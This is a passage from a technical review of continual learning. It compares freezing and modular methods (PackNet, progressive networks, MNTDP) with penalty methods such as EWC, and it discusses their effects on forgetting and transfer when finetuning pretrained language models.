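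PackNet makes each new task use all the earlier tasks' weights, whether or not they are relevant. In the three-task robot sequences, it kept only about a third of the benefit of a useful first task after training on an unrelated second one. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that including the second task's weights may be enough to cause this loss.

### A new column for every task

Progressive networks, which Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Progressive Neural Networks*, never run out of free weights because they add a new network, or column, for each task. They freeze all the earlier columns. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it and, through extra connections, from the corresponding layers of the earlier columns. The new column can therefore use old features without altering them, while its own weights remain free to change.

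Every column connects to all the earlier ones, so ten columns need 45 sets of connections and a hundred need 4,950. The number of parameters and the computation needed to use the network therefore grow with the square of the number of tasks, according to *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Schwarz and colleagues compared a progressive network with 50 separate networks on their sequence of 50 handwritten alphabets. The progressive network had 108 million parameters and averaged 86.5% accuracy, while the separate networks had 5.7 million parameters in total and averaged 88.3%. The connections between columns made the model 19 times as large without improving accuracy.

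Old features can also interfere with new learning. On the last task of CTrL's sequence of unrelated tasks, a progressive network reached 56%, compared with 71% for a fresh network and 57% for plain finetuning. Veniat and colleagues attribute this to the connections that feed features from every old task into the new column. The column could learn to ignore these features, but only from the new task's data. When the last task was a repeat or close variant of the first with much less data, the same connections helped, and the progressive network beat a fresh one by 10 to 29 points. When the last task repeated the first with ten times as much data, however, it finished 17 points below a fresh network. Negative transfer therefore does not require a penalty, since nothing restrains the new column's weights.

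### Learning without a penalty, then storing with one

Progress and Compress, the method for which Schwarz and colleagues developed online EWC, uses just two networks. The "knowledge base" stores all the old tasks, and the "active column" learns the current one. Training alternates between two phases:

- In the progress phase, the knowledge base is frozen and the active column learns the new task with no penalty. It can draw on the knowledge base's features through connections like those in a progressive network.
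- In the compress phase, the active column is frozen and the knowledge base learns to reproduce its outputs on the new task's data, a procedure called distillation. The online EWC penalty protects the old tasks during this phase.

The active column then usually starts again from random weights. The model stays the same size however many tasks it learns, and it needs a signal when the task changes but not a label identifying the task. Retention is no longer guaranteed, because the knowledge base changes after every task and only a penalty protects what it learned from earlier tasks.

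Schwarz and colleagues tested forward transfer on six Atari games. The table shows the score on each new game after training on one, three or five others, as a percentage of the score from training on the new game alone.

| Method | After 1 game | After 3 games | After 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and Compress, column restarted | 127% | 125% | 128% |
| Progress and Compress, column kept | 131% | 114% | 101% |
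| Plain finetuning | 117% | 117% | 98% |
| EWC | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| Online EWC | 53% | 49% | 57% |

The two EWC versions reached only about half the score of a fresh network, even after a single earlier game. Progress and Compress used the same kind of penalty but applied it after the new game had been learned, and its transfer was positive throughout. This is strong evidence that the penalty hindered learning in these games. On a set of similar mazes, online EWC had positive transfer, but less than finetuning or Progress and Compress.

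The Atari scores come from the active column, before compression, so they do not measure how much of the gain the knowledge base keeps. On the 50 alphabets, the knowledge base averaged 70.3% accuracy after one pass through the sequence, close to the 70.0% for online EWC in a single network. After five passes, it led 82.8% to 79.2%. It used 659,000 parameters, against 446,000 stored numbers for online EWC, and both remained below separate networks.

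### Choosing which old features to reuse

PackNet and progressive networks expose each new task to everything learned before. MNTDP, the modular network that Veniat and colleagues proposed alongside the CTrL benchmark, tries to select only what is useful. It divides an image classifier into seven modules, each a block of one or more layers, and keeps a library of trained modules. Each task has its own path through the library, with one module at each level. A new task is learned in four steps:

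1. Run the new task's images through the network for each old task, and test how well a simple nearest-neighbour classifier can label them using the resulting features. The old task with the highest accuracy is treated as the most similar.
2. Build seven candidate networks. Each keeps a different number of that task's lower modules and puts new ones above them.
3. Train the new modules in all seven candidates, with the old modules frozen, and choose the candidate that does best on held-out data.
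4. Add its new modules to the library and discard the rest.

Without these restrictions, a library with 100 modules at each of seven levels would allow 100 trillion paths. MNTDP trains seven paths, however many tasks it has learned. When Veniat and colleagues started from a randomly chosen old task instead of the most similar one, the method shared no modules.

Old modules never change, so performance on old tasks is preserved exactly, but learning later tasks can't improve it. The library grows only when a new task needs new modules. On Split CIFAR-100, where each task was fairly distinct and had plenty of data, MNTDP shared no modules between tasks and used as much memory as separate networks.

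Always placing new modules above old ones assumes that related tasks have similar inputs and differ mainly in their outputs. In the CTrL test where only the background colour of the digits changed, the best solution was to replace the first module and keep the rest, which MNTDP could not do. MNTDP gained 2 points over a fresh network, compared with 27 for EWC.

### A sequence of a hundred tasks

Veniat and colleagues also built a sequence of 100 tasks, each with five classes drawn at random from one of several image collections. Each task had either 25 training images or up to 5,000. The 25-image tasks made up about half of the first 33, three-quarters of the next 33 and all of the last 34. The table gives forgetting in percentage points and computation relative to separate networks. One version of MNTDP trains the candidate paths separately, as described above, and the other trains them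 together with shared new modules.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTDP, candidates trained separately | 75% | 0 | 102 MB | 7.4 |
| MNTDP, candidates trained together | 68% | 0 | 159 MB | 1.5 |
| Separate networks | 57% | 0 | 244 MB | 1 |
| Frozen trunk, new output layers | 43% | 0 | 2.6 MB | 1.6 |
| Online EWC | 27% | 25 | 7.4 MB | 1.1 |
| Plain finetuning | 20% | 35 | 2.4 MB | 1.4 |

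The best version of MNTDP scored 18 points higher than separate networks while using 42% of their memory. Neither method forgets, so the gain must come from reusing old modules. The task sequence strongly favours reuse, because about three-quarters of the tasks have only 25 images and later tasks often include classes from earlier ones. MNTDP needed more than seven times the computation, but its candidates can train in parallel, so the elapsed training time was close to that of separate networks.

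Online EWC finished 48 points behind MNTDP, even though Veniat and colleagues tuned its penalty on the whole sequence, an advantage MNTDP did not have. EWC's network was also far smaller than MNTDP's library, so limited capacity may explain part of the gap. But capacity cannot be EWC's only problem, because a network of about the same size did 16 points better by freezing its trunk after the first task and training only new output layers. This form of freezing is very crude, and in the example sequence that Veniat and colleagues published, the first task consisted of 25 images of digits.

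*Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) tested EWC on CTrL's short sequences, using a single network as large as all the separate networks combined. EWC matched the separate networks' average accuracy, at 62.7%, when the last task repeated the first with less data. It scored 54.2% against their 63.9% on the unrelated tasks, and 53.4% against 63.2% when the last task had much more data. Forgetting accounted for only about two to four points of these gaps, which suggests that the penalty still impaired new learning in a much larger network.

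### When the task's identity is unknown

Ostapenko and colleagues also tested how much MNTDP depends on being told which task each input belongs to. When it was told, its average accuracy on the five short sequences was between 63% and 68%. Accuracy fell to between 33% and 43% when it instead had to choose the path that gave the most confident prediction for each input. The frozen modules still held what they had learned, but the method could not reliably select the right ones.

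Their alternative, local module composition, gives every module a second component that estimates how familiar an input is. The network combines the modules in each layer according to these estimates, and adds a new module when all the estimates indicate that an input is unfamiliar. This method scored between 55% and 69% on the short sequences without the task's identity at test time, though it still required the identity during training.

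Choosing modules becomes harder as the library grows. On the hundred-task sequence, Ostapenko and colleagues got 63.9% accuracy from local composition with 32 modules and about 61% from a version with 98. MNTDP reached 68.9% with 142 modules in the same architecture. Both methods were given the task's identity in this comparison, but local composition used it only to choose the output layer, while MNTDP used it to choose the whole path.

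### Recent comparisons with penalties

The 2026 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, in which robots must combine skills from earlier tasks, directly compares freezing with a penalty. EWC reduced forgetting but made it hard to adjust old parameters for a new combination of skills. PackNet almost eliminated forgetting and had competitive forward transfer, because it could use all the frozen skills and still had free weights to combine them. Replay had the best transfer of the conventional methods, followed by finetuning. The modular world model only matched the transfer a single network had already achieved, so its advantage was in retention.

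Freezing does not guarantee positive transfer in robot learning either. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on the ten Continual World tasks for PackNet, progressive networks and CompoNet, a newer method that also freezes what it learned for old tasks. None showed any forgetting, but their transfer scores were −0.09, −0.03 and −0.13. Plain finetuning scored −0.12, although it had positive transfer in the original benchmark, so the training setup probably matters a lot. The three freezing methods had only three runs each.

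Methods for large pretrained models often add small sets of parameters, called adapters, instead of whole networks. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) describes a growing library of adapters that reuses earlier ones for new robot tasks. On a sequence of three tasks, this method learned about as well as TAIL, an adapter method that is given the task's identity.

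A penalty can work as well as separate adapters when the pretrained features are good. Zheng and colleagues found that EWC-LoRA, which keeps one shared correction to the model's weights, was more accurate than LoRA methods with separate modules for each task. On DomainNet, its accuracy was 3.4 points below joint training, compared with 5.6 points below for SD-LoRA. These final accuracies combine retention with new learning, so the advantage may not extend to forward transfer.

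## Penalties when finetuning a pretrained language model

Someone who finetunes a pretrained language model usually cannot say exactly what the old task was. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from a large collection of documents, and further training often teaches it to follow instructions. Finetuning on one narrow task can damage any of the resulting abilities, such as translating, writing code and solving arithmetic problems. Developers often release a model's parameters without its training data, so the importances are hard to estimate even though the anchor is available.

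EWC needs examples of the old task to calculate the Fisher information that weights its penalty. When the original data are unavailable, researchers run the model on substitute text, such as public web pages or a collection of instructions and answers. If a parameter matters only for an ability that the substitute text leaves out, its estimated importance will be close to zero and finetuning can change it almost freely. SI is harder to apply because it adds up importance during training, and a released model comes without the necessary record of gradients and updates. Five studies from 2026 tested EWC on language models, and none included SI.

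### Transfer from pretraining and between finetuning tasks

A pretrained model usually learns a new task much better than a model that starts from random weights, and this advantage is transfer from pretraining. Transfer between finetuning tasks is the further gain or loss from finetuning the model on another task first. It is measured against a copy of the pretrained model finetuned only on the new task.

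Suppose a model trained from scratch reaches 40% accuracy on a legal task, and a pretrained model finetuned on that task reaches 80%. If the same pretrained model is finetuned on medical text before the legal task, it reaches 75%. Pretraining added 40 points, and finetuning on medical text first reduced that gain by 5. Comparing the 75% model only with the one trained from scratch would show a gain of 35 points and hide the loss.

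### The learning–forgetting frontier

Every method for reducing forgetting has settings that trade new learning against retention. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) therefore finetune each model many times with different settings and record each run's loss on the new task and on pretraining text. The runs that no other run beats on both losses form the learning–forgetting frontier, which shows the best retention attainable at each level of new-task performance.

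Two methods can't be ranked by testing them at a single penalty strength. In the earlier example with two weights, task A depends heavily on the first weight and only slightly on the second, while task B requires their sum to rise. Task B's loss is 2 before training.

| Method | B's final loss | Rise in A's loss |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, λ = 100 | 1.65 | 0.002 |
| Uniform L2, stiffness 0.5 | 0.08 | 3.23 |
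| EWC, λ = 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

In this example, the third row shows that EWC does about a twenty-fifth as much damage to A as the uniform penalty at the same loss on B. The first two rows compare the penalties at different losses on B, so a researcher could conclude from them either that EWC retains better or that the uniform penalty learns better. Changing λ moves EWC along a frontier between retaining A and learning B, and that frontier is better than the uniform penalty's.

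Plain finetuning also involves a trade-off between learning and retention, because a lower learning rate or a shorter run usually reduces both learning and forgetting. A penalty that reduces forgetting by making the model learn less may therefore be no better than these simpler changes. Showing that EWC improves the trade-off requires evidence of better retention at equal new-task performance, preferably compared with plain finetuning at several learning rates.

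### Small models with known pretraining data

Li and colleagues pretrained their own models, so they could estimate importance on text from the same source as the pretraining data. They mainly asked whether the optimiser used in pretraining affects later forgetting. AdamW, a variant of Adam, is the standard choice. The newer Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update equally large in every direction.

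They pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from the web collection DCLM. They then finetuned each model on 20 million tokens of mathematics, music or general instructions. The Muon models always reached a lower pretraining loss than the AdamW models, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining data, the AdamW models had the better frontier after finetuning. For models with 60 million parameters, this happened at about 80 pretraining tokens per parameter.

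Li and colleagues then tested whether the reversal still occurred with two methods of reducing forgetting. For EWC, they estimated the Fisher information from 100 batches of DCLM text that the models had not seen, and tried λ values of 1,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 40,000. For replay, they replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the finetuning tokens with DCLM text. Both methods reduced forgetting and could delay the reversal, from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter on two of the four datasets. With large amounts of pretraining data, AdamW still performed better, except in one EWC test at the largest amount.

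These experiments compare Muon with AdamW under the same protection. They don't quantify how far EWC's frontier is from plain finetuning's, so some of the reduction in forgetting could come from learning less. The substitute text was about as suitable as possible because it came from the pretraining source, which the researchers also used to measure forgetting. But a model can lose a particular skill without much change in its average loss on web text.

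*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses forgetting by making the pretrained model less sensitive to changes in its parameters. EWC discourages movement in directions where it estimates high curvature, while sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reduces the curvature. At each pretraining step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters.

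For a model with 60 million parameters and 192 billion pretraining tokens, SAM reduced forgetting by 80% after finetuning on computer code. The pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an AdamW model with the same finetuning loss. With EWC added during finetuning, the SAM models still had a strictly better frontier than the AdamW models. This comparison does not show whether EWC improves on plain finetuning of a SAM model.

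Watts and colleagues also tested the quadratic approximation on which EWC relies. They compared the observed forgetting with ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the parameters during finetuning and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The formula usually overestimated forgetting. It was accurate at low finetuning learning rates and became less so as the learning rate or the amount of pretraining grew. A penalty based on curvature at the anchor might therefore restrict these models more than necessary when the parameters move far. The test did not measure the additional error from EWC's diagonal importances.

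### Translation: general abilities and translation instructions

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that EWC can move the frontier. It compares eleven methods of reducing forgetting, grouped by what each uses as a reference: additional data, the model's own outputs or the original parameters. It places EWC in the data group because its importances depend on the examples used to estimate them, even though its penalty applies to the parameters.

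In the first stage, they finetuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on roughly a million sentence pairs. They trained separately on translation into English from Amharic, Arabic and Spanish. They computed EWC's importances from part of the Tülu 3 collection of instructions and answers. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score based on reference translations, and general ability with the average score on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

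The table shows results for Amharic. For each method, it gives the setting with the highest sum of the two scores.

| Method | Translation quality | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| Plain finetuning | 71.5 | 38.6 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | 70.9 | 42.4 |
| EWC-DR, λ = 1,000 | 71.3 | 38.6 |
| Averaging with a model trained on general data | 70.5 | 41.8 |
| Mixing general data into training | 69.1 | 40.7 |
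| Penalising changes in outputs | 71.2 | 39.7 |

Plain finetuning gained 25.9 points in translation and lost 6.3 points in general ability. EWC gained 0.6 points less in translation but prevented 3.8 points of the loss. Comparing one configuration per method could mislead, but Scholz and colleagues tested 95 configurations across the three languages. For almost every configuration of another method, some EWC setting scored higher on both translation and general ability. Plain finetuning and a few other methods could score a few tenths of a point higher in translation than the best EWC setting, but they lost several points in general ability.

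EWC-DR, the repaired version of EWC, did much better than the original on image classification but worse than it here. Scholz and colleagues dropped EWC-DR from the second stage.

That stage used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a million sentence pairs, split equally between the two directions of translation. It also tested whether the model could still follow instructions to use a formal tone, to use masculine or feminine word forms, or to make the translation longer or shorter. The last column of the table averages the Spanish model's scores on these three controls.

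| Method | Translation quality | General abilities | Translation controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Plain finetuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC, importance from general instructions | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, importance from control examples | 87.0 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| EWC, importance from both | 87.0 | 63.3 | 35.0 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
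| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Mixing in general and control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same mix with differently worded prompts | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

When its importances were computed from general instructions, EWC prevented about 85% of the loss in general ability at the same COMET score as plain finetuning. Its score on BLEU, a second measure of translation quality, was slightly lower, at 30.0 against 30.4 for plain finetuning. But EWC prevented only about 8% of the loss in translation controls. For example, when asked for a formal Spanish translation, the EWC model used the informal "contigo" where the original model had used the formal "con usted". Similarly, in Arabic, EWC lost 0.7 points of general ability, against 8.3 for plain finetuning, but scored only 3.8 points higher on the controls (32.7 against 28.9).

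Scholz and colleagues also estimated importance on 1,600 examples of formality and gender control, because the general instructions used as substitute data may not reveal which parameters matter for controlling a translation. The control score stayed near that of plain finetuning, and general ability fell. Importance was distributed across the model's layers in nearly the same way whichever data they used, although individual parameters within a layer could still differ.

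This makes poor coverage a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. All three EWC runs used λ = 1,000, and different examples can produce very different Fisher values. The same λ may therefore have given a much weaker penalty when importance was computed from the control examples. The comparison also does not show how much control a stronger penalty would preserve, or how much it would harm translation.

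Scholz and colleagues think the cause is the finetuning gradient. Translation training may have little effect on the parameters behind general abilities, so a moderate penalty is enough to hold them in place. But the controls are part of translation, so every training batch pushes on the parameters they depend on. If so, the two tasks need different values for the same weights, a conflict that accurate importances alone cannot resolve. Scholz and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they did not measure how far individual parameters moved.

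Selective projection decay did better on the controls without substitute data. It pulls a group of weights towards the original model only when a gradient-based test indicates that the update is moving in a harmful direction. It gained 0.8 points in translation, compared with 1.0 for EWC, so it may have done better on the controls partly because it learned less. Even so, the result shows that pulling weights towards their original values can preserve much more of the performance on the controls than EWC did in these runs.

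Mixing control examples into the training data preserved the controls best, but only when the test used the same prompts. When the prompts were worded differently, the average fell to 33.7. A mix that included gender control but not formality control raised gender accuracy to 77.9%, compared with 17.8% for plain finetuning, but left formality control slightly worse. Much of the apparent retention was therefore specific to the examples and prompts in the mix.

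Penalising changes in outputs failed because the penalty compared the finetuned model with the original only on the translation data, where the model had to change to learn. It did not directly restrict answers to mathematics or coding questions, and general ability ended only two points above plain finetuning.

### Skill retrieval: the missing control

*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit attributed to EWC and similar methods came mainly from gentler training. The paper's model helps an AI agent choose among 34,396 "skills", written procedures for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet or repairing software. It converts tasks and skills into lists of numbers and retrieves the skills that most closely match a task.

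Murtaza and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on 13,271 examples, nearly all of them synthetic. An aggressive version of LoRA improved retrieval on synthetic tasks but made it worse on real ones. A conservative version used smaller correction matrices and a quarter of the learning rate, and changed only the attention layers. The researchers combined the conservative version with EWC, a uniform L2 penalty, output matching or a penalty on changes to the skills' numerical representations.

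The table gives the share of the correct skills that appeared in the first ten results. The last row comes from a separate sweep of settings, with the penalty strength set to zero.

| Method | 21 real tasks | 2,414 synthetic tasks | 10 other real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.850 |
| Aggressive LoRA, no penalty | 0.507 | 0.577 | 0.650 |
| Conservative LoRA with EWC | 0.540 | 0.607 | 0.850 |
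| Conservative LoRA with uniform L2 | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| Conservative LoRA with output matching | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| Conservative LoRA, no penalty | 0.539 | 0.610 | 0.850 |

Every conservative version, with or without a penalty, learned more and forgot less than the aggressive one. EWC had no measurable effect on the frontier or the model's position on it. The four protected versions' scores changed by the same amount on each of the 31 real tasks, which suggests that the penalties had little effect. The formulas for EWC and L2 average the penalty over all the trainable parameters, so the pull on each one is tiny unless λ is very large. Murtaza and colleagues do not give EWC's λ.

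They also tested the models on six general search benchmarks. On a collection of financial questions, the original model retrieved 47.6% of the relevant documents in its first ten results, conservative LoRA with EWC retrieved 46.6%, and aggressive LoRA retrieved 36.5%. These larger tests confirm that the conservative models retained their search ability. However, the tests did not include a conservative model without a penalty, so they cannot show what EWC contributed. The experiment also cannot test whether EWC's substitute data covered the right abilities, because conservative training left almost no forgetting for EWC to prevent.

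### Eight finetuning tasks in sequence

The anchor can also move after each finetuning task, and EWC may then stop protecting the original model. In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) finetuned four models with seven to nine billion parameters on eight tasks in sequence. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and the tasks included science questions, meeting summaries, German text simplification and code completion. They used three task orders, giving twelve combinations of model and order.

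Their own method, SVC, splits each weight matrix into components called singular-vector channels. Each channel detects one direction in a layer's input and produces one direction in its output, with a certain strength. SVC can change the strength of every channel, but the directions of only a selected few. It selects these by estimating how much each channel would help with the new task and how much changing it would disturb the layer's outputs on general text. The general text is 20,000 web documents and 10,000 pieces of Python code.

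The following scores are averages of the published results over the twelve combinations. The score just after training can be calculated from the final score and the forgetting. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that tests an ability the model had before training on the sequence.

| Method | Score just after training | Forgetting | Final score | School mathematics |
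|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning of all parameters | 43.7 | 13.0 | 32.4 | 7.7% |
| EWC | 43.2 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 7.8% |
| LoRA, one adapter throughout | 51.0 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 42.7% |
| SVC | 52.6 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 58.3% |

EWC learned new tasks almost as well as plain finetuning and forgot about three points less. This is weak evidence of a small improvement in the trade-off between learning and forgetting. EWC forgot less in only eight of the twelve combinations, and one combination, Llama 3 in the third task order, accounts for more than half of the total difference. Because the experiment used only one penalty strength and one learning rate, it cannot show whether EWC improves the trade-off or only trades some learning for less forgetting.

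On school mathematics, EWC gave essentially no protection. Its penalty used the parameters from the preceding task as the anchor and estimated importance for previous tasks, with no data to represent pretraining. SVC had a general collection of text for this purpose. The collection included Python, which made it well suited to one of the two tests of earlier abilities, Python programming. A fairer comparison would give EWC the same text and use the original model as its anchor.

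The penalty may also have been far too weak. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, whereas Scholz and colleagues' selected runs used 100 or 1,000 and Li and colleagues tried up to 40,000. These values are not directly comparable, but a poor result at one untuned strength is weak evidence of what EWC could achieve. LoRA also did much better than both methods that updated every parameter, which suggests that the choice of trainable parameters and learning rate mattered more than this penalty.

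The sequence could have tested forward transfer between finetuning tasks, but Wang and colleagues do not report EWC's baseline scores for learning each task alone. None of the other four language-model studies measures this kind of transfer either. Scholz and colleagues found that finetuning on Amharic slightly improved translation from German, from 82.9 to 83.6 with plain finetuning and 83.9 with EWC. These scores measure performance on an untrained language pair, so they do not show whether the model would then learn German translation faster or better.

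In the EWC-LoRA experiments on a pretrained image model, the penalty greatly improved retention on ImageNet-R but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Good retention in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model will do better on its next finetuning task.
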